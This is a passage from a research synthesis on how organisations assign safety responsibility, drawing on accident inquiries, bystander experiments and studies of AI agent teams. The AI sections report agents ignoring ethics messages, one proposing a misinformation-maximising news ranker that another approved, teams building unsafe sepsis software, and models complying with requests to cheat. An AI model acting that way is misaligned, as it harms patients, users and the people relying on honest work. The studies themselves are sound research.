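Woods compares safety to a shared fishery. Each team that cuts a corner to meet a deadline uses up a little of the safety margin they all share, and together they can exhaust it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities often managed fisheries and irrigation better with several overlapping authorities than with the usual remedy, a single authority that commands everyone. By analogy, this suggests giving both a central unit and the product teams some authority over safety, but Woods did not test the design on companies.

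### Perrow's dilemma

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason why neither structure may be enough. He sorted technologies by two properties. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, so a fault can spread before anyone works out what to do. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators may not see. He considered a dam tightly coupled but fairly simple, a university complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear power station both complex and tightly coupled.

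A tightly coupled system needs central control, because staff have to carry out prescribed steps at once. If it is also complex, it needs local discretion, because the people nearest the equipment are best placed to investigate something strange, and a rule written in advance may not fit it. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both demands. He concluded that serious accidents were inevitable in such systems, and that society should abandon some of these systems, including nuclear power.

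Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that rank and procedure governed routine work, but that the people with the most relevant knowledge made the decisions when conditions became difficult. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Long training gave people shared priorities, which made it safer to let them act without orders.

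Both sides chose cases that suited their theories, since Perrow began with a nuclear accident and the other side with organisations known for safety. Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the hallmark of a high-reliability organisation is that it can work in a centralised or decentralised way, as the situation requires. But the report also repeats Perrow's warning that extra layers of protection add complexity and can cause failures of their own.

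The dilemma looks less severe for an AI company deciding whether to release a model, because it usually has time to let specialists investigate an odd test result and then leave the decision to a central body. There may be much less time once the model is operating. If an insurer's AI claims assistant starts wrongly refusing claims, for example, the insurer needs someone on the spot who can switch it off without asking the developer.

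### Challenger and Columbia

Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket had failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to NASA's teleconference with Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, on the eve of the launch.

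The safety staff could have put together the figures on seal damage, which nobody had done, and noticed the trend. More than half of the flights from the tenth onwards had shown seal damage or gas leaking past a seal. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across NASA and had 20 staff. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At the centre that managed the boosters, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development, the arrangement Hopkins warns about.

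Safety officials were not always vigilant either. In 1983, the safety director at another NASA centre submitted a change that required project offices to report far fewer problems to shuttle managers. The Commission found that, as a result, managers stopped receiving reports of flight safety problems and trends.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff across the agency still depended on other programmes for funding. Congress's auditors criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not changed it when Columbia launched in January 2003. The loss of Columbia therefore cannot show how a fully independent safety department would have performed.

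During Columbia's final launch, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown the damage. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and its seven crew members died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff were present in the groups discussing the foam but were "largely silent". It concluded that this was because they lacked resources and technical capability independent of the shuttle programme. The programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from each centre, so it was paying the people who were supposed to check it. One official held four overlapping roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The programme could also waive its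 own technical requirements. It had waivers for 3,233 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

This contradicts Ball's claim that safety teams raised concerns before both accidents and that managers ignored them. The warnings came mainly from engineers working on the technical problems. The safety staff were absent or silent, so managers cannot have grown tired of warnings from them.

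Other findings support him. The board found that NASA had separated system safety from mainstream engineering, which left it too weak to influence design. Before the previous flight, the headquarters safety office presented an estimate of a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same part of the tank. The investigators later found that foam had come off there on about one flight in ten. An office with closer ties to the engineers might have caught the error.

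The board, however, recommended more central authority. As board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board proposed an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's requirements, be the only body able to waive them, and verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

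NASA had already tried something close to Ball's alternative when the Kennedy Space Center moved its safety staff into the department that prepared shuttles for flight. The board thought this made them even more dependent on the programme and put them at risk of becoming too familiar with the work they had to check. The Columbia case therefore supports Ball's worry about isolated safety staff, but not the idea that moving them into product teams is enough. The board proposed putting experienced engineers in charge of the requirements and keeping them independent of the people responsible for the schedule.

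### Texas City

In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Fuel escaped and exploded, killing 15 people. BP then set up an independent panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state. The panel reported in 2007 on safety at all five of BP's American refineries.

The Baker panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns injuries such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP had mistaken declining injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. It had also given refinery managers wide discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. This fits Hopkins's argument that BP's decentralised structure contributed to a "blindness to major risk" (quoted in Balu).

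The loss of technical knowledge may also have mattered, and a separate reporting line would not have replaced it. Dekker, citing the panel, notes that BP had cut several thousand American jobs before the explosion and outsourced work on refining technology, and that many experienced engineers had left.

The panel recommended clearer accountability for process safety at every level, from executives to refinery staff, and better expert support for the managers who ran the plants. It also wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's board for at least five years. Refinery managers would keep their responsibility for safety, but people outside the refineries would help them and check their work. The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion, so it did not establish whether the organizational weaknesses it found across the refineries led to the deaths at Texas City.

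### When several organisations share the work

The Deepwater Horizon disaster raises the question of how responsibility is divided between companies. In April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, destroying the drilling rig and killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

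The US national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in 2011 that important information had stayed inside individual companies or groups, so people on the rig had to make decisions without all the evidence. Halliburton had sent BP a laboratory result suggesting that the cement would be unstable, but the commission found no sign that Halliburton had drawn attention to it or that BP had asked about it. Transocean had narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea four months earlier, but did not adequately pass on the lessons to the crew in the Gulf.

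This case gives Dekker and Ball some support, because BP had safety procedures. Dekker and Pitzer point out that the blowout followed six years of supposedly injury-free work. Managers could learn little from injury counts about whether the well was under control. But better cooperation among BP's teams would not have been enough either, because other companies had some of the missing knowledge.

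The commission also found that the federal agency regulating the safety of offshore drilling had a conflict of interest, because it also collected revenue from the drilling. The commission recommended a separate safety agency with its own technical experts, and proposed that the oil industry set up a safety institute to inspect companies and share lessons. Both bodies would check the drilling companies' work, but the companies would still be responsible for doing it safely.

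The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the risk of a regulator relying on the company it regulates. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification on its behalf, so the people checking the aircraft knew it well but were paid by its manufacturer.

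A congressional committee reported in 2020 that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees with these delegated powers reported undue pressure. Several employees with these powers also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, with results the pilot called catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA. An international review in 2019 found that information about MCAS was so scattered through the certification documents that the FAA could not assess the system as a whole.

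Congress and the FAA kept delegation in place. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A 2020 law required the FAA to approve the individuals who carry out the delegated work and barred companies from interfering with them. Boeing also reorganized so that its engineers reported to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each aircraft business.

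Boeing's delegated staff were close to the work, which Ball values, but they also depended on the company, as Hopkins fears. An AI regulator that lets developers test their own models would face a similar trade-off. It would save money and gain expertise, but the testers would need a safe way to report bad results to someone outside the company.

### The submarine programme that stopped losing submarines

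On 10 April 1963, the American submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy believes a pipe joint failed and let in seawater, which short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then probably blocked the system that should have brought the submarine back to the surface.

During Thresher's last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints and found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard in total. But the shipyard had instructions not to let the inspections delay the vessel.

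The Navy responded within two months by creating SUBSAFE, a programme for certifying that submarines can keep water out and recover if it gets in. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), made to Congress, reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. DVIDS (2026), the US military's media service, confirms that the Navy has still never lost a certified submarine.

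SUBSAFE divides authority among three independent offices. Programme managers look after cost, schedule and performance, and must make sure their submarines meet the requirements. A technical authority sets those requirements and decides on exceptions. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's work. Sullivan explained that any of the three can stop a submarine's certification until they resolve the problem.

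The Columbia board compared this arrangement with the shuttle programme's.

| Question | Space shuttle before 2003 | Submarines under SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls exceptions to technical requirements? | The shuttle programme | The technical authority |
| Who funds the independent checks? | Largely the programme under review | Sources separate from programme management |
| Who can stop the process on safety grounds? | Shuttle managers; a 2002 review found no truly independent safety function with this power | Programme manager, technical authority or safety office |

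SUBSAFE also addresses several of Ball's concerns. It has a narrow purpose, and other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors, so its staff do not have to watch everything. Other employees cannot treat safety as someone else's job either. Workers sign for the work they do, and many designers and senior managers go to sea on a submarine's first trials. In annual training, staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

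The programme also covers contractors. The Navy writes the requirements into its contracts, assigns a government supervisor to each contractor, and audits both the contractor's process and the finished work. If the records are missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. The Navy has enough bargaining power to impose this on its suppliers. An insurer renting a language model has much less, and may have to accept whatever test results the developer provides.

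Dekker's worry about complacency also applies. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had made the safety and quality office independent only in 1985, a change Sullivan described as an attempt to strengthen compliance reviews. The office's audits helped expose the problems.

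This date makes it harder to credit the independent office with the whole record, because no certified submarine sank in the 22 years before then either. SUBSAFE introduced new design rules, better control of materials, more testing and regular audits from the 1960s, and any of these may have mattered more than having an independent office.

The Navy's comparison also makes the improvement look larger than it probably was, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats or happened during the world wars. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, or about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost roughly ten more by 2026, but it lost only Scorpion. That is still a large difference, but two of the three earlier losses had causes that SUBSAFE doesn't mainly address. One submarine sank after a battery explosion and fire, and another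 after a collision. It is also unclear whether SUBSAFE would have saved Scorpion. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented, while NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs it, has since said that Scorpion sank for unknown reasons.

### Applying these findings to AI companies

Accident inquiries usually begin with a failure, so it is hard to know how common the same structure is among organisations that have not had one. Many companies may pay their safety staff from production budgets and never have a disaster. None of the inquiries compared accident rates across similar companies with different structures, which researchers would need to do to estimate the effect of this funding arrangement.

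The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also looked at successes, including the US Navy's submarine safety (SUBSAFE) and reactor programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The board reported that 2.9% of launches involving the corporation failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. But the Air Force may also have used different rockets or spent more on each launch, so the figures do not isolate the effect of independent checking.

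Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. Hopkins argued that senior managers who visited Deepwater Horizon a few hours before the blowout missed a chance to investigate signs of trouble and prevent the disaster. Dekker and Pitzer criticise his account because they think people who know the outcome overestimate how easily anyone could have predicted it. The same bias could make a silent safety department look more important than it was, since it is easy to imagine that its staff would have given the right warning if they had spoken.

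The structure of the safety office was not the only cause of the Columbia accident. The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its budget and workforce in the 1990s, as Warwick reported, and was under pressure to meet a schedule for the International Space Station. A more independent safety office might have resisted some of that pressure, but it would still have needed enough skilled people to examine the foam.

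The Navy can test a submarine's pipe joint against a known pressure and write down what counts as a pass, but AI developers have much less agreement on what a safe model is or how to measure it. Without a clear requirement to point to, a central safety unit has to argue from judgment, and it will need more help from the researchers who trained the model. This strengthens the case for keeping safety staff close to model development, but not for letting the product manager decide their pay.

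Releasing a model is like launching a shuttle in that one company can delay the decision while someone checks for problems. After release, the developer can still fix or withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. An office with the power to stop a release is therefore most useful before the release, and deployers need their own staff to respond to problems that appear later.

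## Experiments with people and with teams of AI agents

Psychologists test for diffusion of responsibility by staging the same small emergency many times and changing only the number of people who could respond. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments with whole teams of AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task over many steps by writing code, editing files and sending messages. These experiments are useful because investigators cannot rerun a real accident to see whether a different safety department would have prevented it.

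### Bystanders who could not see each other

In 1964, a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The New York Times reported that 38 people had seen the attack and that none had called the police. Researchers have since questioned that account, but it led two psychologists to ask whether people help less when they know others could help.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited students to discuss college life over an intercom, each from a separate room. The other voices were recordings. One belonged to a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later stammered, begged for help, choked and went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out whether anyone else had gone for help. The main comparison involved 52 women, who had different beliefs about how many people were listening.

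| Others who could hear the seizure | Students who reported it before the voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually went for help, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do. When several people can help, each feels less pressure to act, expects less of the blame, and can assume that somebody else has already gone for help.

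The victim needs only one person to act. If each of n listeners has a probability P of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − P)^n

From the figures in the table, the victim's chance of getting help before his voice cut out was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. Adding listeners made almost no difference, much like adding checkers in the economic models, where each makes less effort because others are also checking. The extra listeners also delayed help. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had acted, but nobody in the largest groups had.

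At the airline Dekker described, having a one-person safety department kept other staff from leaving safety to the specialists. Darley and Latané tested for a similar effect by telling some students that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five students in this condition still went for help. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but the result gives no sign that a better-qualified listener made them less likely to act.

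### What bystanders do in real emergencies

Later experiments confirmed the effect, though it is modest on average. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined data from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous situations, perhaps because people recognise danger quickly. It was also smaller when the bystanders knew one another, and when the others were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

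Outside the laboratory, victims usually get help. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of the conflicts, at least one bystander tried to calm the situation or help a victim. The odds that somebody stepped in were about 10% higher for each extra bystander.

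This is compatible with the laboratory results. On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so about 77% of the people in the footage did nothing, but there were enough people for somebody to act. The footage cannot show what the same people would have done alone, and busy streets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. *Would I be Helped?* also counted attempts to help whether or not they worked. According to the review *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, other studies of filmed conflicts found that bystanders were more successful in larger groups and when they coordinated.

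In a street fight, unlike in the intercom experiment, everyone can see the emergency and each other. Most AI safety work is probably closer to the intercom experiment. An engineer who notices an odd test result may not be sure that it matters, and an insurer often cannot see whether the developer has tested a model for conflicting documents. Colleagues usually know one another, which should weaken the effect inside a company, but people at different companies who could act may never have met.

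### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can help people benefit from acts they would be ashamed to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people to report ten die rolls that they saw in private. Participants earned from one cent for reporting a one to six cents for reporting a six, so they could earn more by lying.

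About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. This fell to about 50% among those who trained the machine by choosing a set of examples, and to about 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

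The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so about 14% of people choosing at random would have been classed as honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI model. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. About half the people who were asked to cheat as much as possible refused, although they would have earned more by complying, whereas GPT-4 and three other language models mostly did as asked. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often.

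An insurer that replaces claims staff with an AI agent could therefore lose an unplanned safeguard, the willingness of some employees to refuse improper orders. Köbis and colleagues tried to restore it by adding warnings to the models' instructions. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on cheating in the particular task, placed alongside the user's request, but they also considered it the hardest to apply widely. A developer cannot write such a ban for every possible use of a model, but an insurer could write one for claims.

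### One agent against a team

Developers usually test how a model behaves on its own, but companies increasingly use several agents together. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Two tasks were software projects, and the other ten were requests for business advice, based on conduct for which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

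The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. On average, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethical ones. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a bank wants to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent would not target the most profitable customers because it judged this predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team suggested finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

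Single agents refused more often than teams, which earned them high ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap on the consulting tasks remained after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. Because an AI model had done the grading, they also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them whether a single agent or a team had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 for ethics and the teams' 0.38. The raters were not ethicists, and they agreed only moderately with the AI grader about individual proposals, but they found the same overall gap.

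The transcripts suggest how the teams came to neglect ethics. Agents with a broad role raised concerns, while agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, did the work without raising any. Some of the agents with narrow jobs ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders. In one of the software projects, an agent proposed a way of ranking news articles that would maximise misinformation. A second agent approved it, even though it had developed a more balanced method itself.

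Shen and colleagues also tested 90 different consulting teams, varying their size, roles and lines of communication. None of these mattered much, but the share of agents told to ignore ethics had a clearer effect. Some teams had a hub-and-spoke structure, but this described who could email whom, so the result is not evidence about placing safety staff in product teams.

The choice of model mattered more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 48 points out of 100 to under 5 on the consulting tasks. It almost disappeared on one of the two software tasks but remained at 14 points on the other. Two models from OpenAI showed no consistent gap. One of these, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, which left less room for a team to do worse.

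### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Several of the same researchers then tested whether changing a team's structure could close the gap. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The basic team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the project among the coders, who each got one part and could not message one another.

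The agents had 400 patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished software on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases, and the business goal was to spend an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500.

No software could meet both goals. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases requires treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if the software makes no other mistakes. A budget of $1,000 pays for treating only 14 people, or half of those with sepsis. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide which to give up.

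Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models, and measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the software caught. The team's average was about 59 percentage points below the single agent's with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, 36 points below with Opus 4.7 and 35 points below with Opus 4.6. The gap was only about 5 points with the older Opus 4.1 and 1 point with the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Better models therefore did not make teams safer on this task, although Opus 4.5 had in the earlier study.

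They tried three ways of assigning responsibility for the safety of the whole system:

- **Everyone responsible.** Each coder was personally responsible for the whole system and had to fix any safety problem they saw, whichever part it came from.
- **Escalation.** Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do.
- **Safety lead.** One of the eight coders had to make sure that the finished system was safe, and could change any file in the project.

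Making every coder responsible did not close the gap, and neither did escalation. The first arrangement resembled the intercom experiment in some ways, because each coder had seven colleagues with the same duty. Escalation works only if somebody first finds a problem, and the manager could read the project's files but not edit them. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

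Srinivasan and colleagues also tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. None reliably closed the gap, even with instructions to check the safety of the whole system.

The safety lead worked much better, especially when the manager also wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the basic team's average. The last column shows how much better the single agent did than the basic team.

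| Model | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 | 59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 | 1 |

Only teams with both the lead and the document reliably came within the range of the single agents' results. With Opus 4.7, these teams still scored 7 points below the ordinary single agent's average. Group chat closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview but none of it with Opus 4.6, so a company could not rely on group chat without testing it with its own model.

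With Mythos Preview, the basic team must have started at 16% or lower, because it gained 84 points and a score cannot exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the single agent caught at most about 75% of the cases, well short of the 95% goal. Comparing a team with a single agent therefore tests whether teamwork made things worse, but a team that matches the single agent could still produce unsafe software.

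### How much testing and fixing explain

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that the teams did worse because nobody took charge of checking the finished software. An AI model read the transcripts of every run and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole system on real data, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Although any of its nine agents could have done these things, the basic team with Mythos Preview tested the software and found harm less often than the single agent, and was less likely to try to fix the harm it found. In the street footage, by contrast, a larger crowd made it more likely that somebody would step in.

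They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate behaviour. It starts with the average gap between single agents and basic teams, allowing for differences between models. It then compares runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it. The equation is roughly

safety score = effect of the model + effect of the arrangement + a × T + b × D + c × F

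T is 1 if any agent tested the whole system and 0 if none did. D and F are coded the same way for discovering harm and trying to fix it. If teams did worse only because they tested, discovered harm and tried to fix it less often, the effect of the arrangement should shrink to about zero once the equation includes all three variables.

Across the five models, the single agents' advantage was 24.1 points. It fell to 18.4 after accounting for testing, to 16.8 after adding discovery and to 3.9 after adding attempts to fix the problem. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the advantage. Most of the drop came with the attempts to fix the problem, so a company that adds tests without giving anyone the job of acting on the results might gain little.

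The same behaviours account for 76% of the improvement from the safety lead, but only 6% of that from the safety document. The document did not make agents test more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder more cautious about their own part, which may be why it worked well alongside a lead.

The 84% does not prove cause and effect. The researchers chose each team's structure, so they can say that it changed the results, but they did not choose which teams tested their software. A cautious agent might both test more and treat more patients, in which case some of the effect credited to testing would be due to caution. The AI model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each positive finding with a quotation.

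"Diffusion of responsibility" may also be the wrong name for what happened in the basic team. In the intercom experiment, everyone could have helped and each could leave it to the others. In the basic team, each coder had a specific part to write and nobody had the job of checking the whole. Staying within an assigned task can be sensible, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that changes things outside its task can also do damage. The basic team's problem looks more like a gap in the assignment of work, one of the faults that Ryan, Porter and colleagues look for in their models of responsibility. But the arrangement in which everyone was responsible failed, which suggests that a shared duty is not enough to fill the gap.

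### A news recommender and business advice

The results were weaker when Srinivasan and colleagues asked the agents to build software that recommends 50 news articles. The safety goal was to have misinformation in no more than 5% of the articles, and the business goal was at least 5 million views. The false articles tended to attract the most views. A full list of 50 could not meet either goal. Only 45 of the 90 available articles were genuine, so at least 10% of the list had to be misinformation, and even the 50 most popular articles would have had only about 4.3 million views in total.

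Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company that tested its agents on only one of these tasks would have misjudged the gaps on the other.

The safety lead alone made little difference. Across the five models, it raised the average safety score by 1.5 points, compared with 5.3 for the document and 8.5 for both together. The single agents' advantage was 12.4 points. Testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted for 16% of that advantage, a share that was not statistically significant. Agents in the basic teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so there were few discoveries to act on.

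Differences in design may explain more of this gap. In the study by Shen and colleagues, single agents usually combined an AI predictor with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in all capitals, while teams almost always relied on the predictor alone. If the same thing happened here, somebody would have had to ask for safeguards before the coders started work. They could do that in a written specification, but a final check may come too late.

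Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consulting tasks with an ethics lead who had authority over the team but stood outside its chain of command. With Opus 4.1, this raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding the document raised it further. The sepsis lead was one of the coders, so a lead could succeed from either position. Both leads had a clear duty and the power to act on it. Most of the other models had smaller gaps on the consulting tasks, which left less for a lead to improve.

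### Agents that work for different people

The agents in these teams all worked towards the same goals, but developers, deployers and users often want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to the second case, in which several users shared a resource such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared, in 77 scenarios, one coordinating agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had their own agent. Most scenarios measured how well the group did overall, and only some concerned safety.

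The coordinator generally did better. On the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams also had more inactive agents. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

A lead helped with the budget, but not in every scenario. When agents arranged a group order or booking, one often completed it before reading the others' messages. Letting only a lead complete the order worked no better than running the same scenario again. When a technical block made the agent read its messages first, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% after a simple rerun.

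The clinic results are the best evidence here for a distributed structure. Patients' agents competed for urgent appointments at a full clinic, and the researchers gave every agent the same specific instructions, such as to book a visit that day instead of offering an alternative. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, while a coordinator without those instructions achieved 84%. Making everyone responsible for safety in general failed on the sepsis task, but the shared instructions may have worked because each agent could tell exactly what it had to do. This suggests that contracts in an AI supply chain should name particular tests and warnings. If every party only promises to "ensure safety", each has to guess what the others will do.

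### From AI teams to companies

A company that uses teams of AI agents can apply these results fairly directly, after testing its own model and task. Applying them to human staff takes more care. The comparison between a team and a single agent has no real equivalent in a large company, because no one engineer can build and check everything alone. The comparison between ways of organising a team is more useful.

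Srinivasan and colleagues could create a safety lead with a few sentences of instructions. The other agents had no reason to resent the appointment, and the lead had no bonus that depended on finishing the product. A human lead may start a quarrel by rewriting a colleague's work or lose a promotion by delaying a launch. Hopkins's concern about who decides a safety specialist's pay does not arise in the experiment, so the experiment probably makes the role look easier than it is.

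Other differences could make human teams safer than these agents. Engineers may look beyond their own task because they remember an earlier accident, fear a lawsuit or worry about their reputation. They can also refuse to continue, as many of the human agents did when participants in Köbis and colleagues' study asked them to cheat.

The tasks were unusual too, because the agents could improve safety only by giving up some of the business goal. In the kitchen floor case, by contrast, deleting the old policy document would have made the assistant safer while giving up almost nothing. The experiments therefore mainly show how agents choose between conflicting goals. They provide less evidence about whether a team would find an improvement that everyone wanted and that required little sacrifice.

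All of the evidence for the safety lead on the sepsis and news tasks comes from Claude models, and the gap varied greatly even among those. It also comes from teams in which one agent could change any part of the software. An insurer could let one of its engineers change the claims assistant's documents, instructions and limits, but the engineer would still have to ask the developer to fix the model.

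## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Unlike the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, people in similar jobs at companies have managers, budgets and colleagues with deadlines. Researchers have interviewed many of them. Most of those interviewed do what the industry calls "responsible AI" work, which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety.

### How much interviews can show

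*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, that gathered evidence from people working in industry. The nine reviewers, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, searched databases, followed citations until they found nothing new, and read every paper themselves.

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, sometimes alongside interviews. Only two ran controlled experiments.

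Interviews are good evidence about workload and authority. Someone who tests models for bias knows whether they had two days or two weeks, and whether their manager delayed the launch when they asked, but they can't know how many people the product would have harmed if they had worked in a different department.

A company with a safety department may report more problems simply because it employs people to look for them, so comparing complaints between companies does not show which is safer. Among the Finnish construction sites that Dekker cites, those with lower incident counts had more deaths. Interviews, like the accident inquiries, do not measure harm at similar companies with different structures, so they cannot show which structure prevents it.

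Most of the studies are also about older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict who will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may produce different problems.

### From volunteers to formal roles

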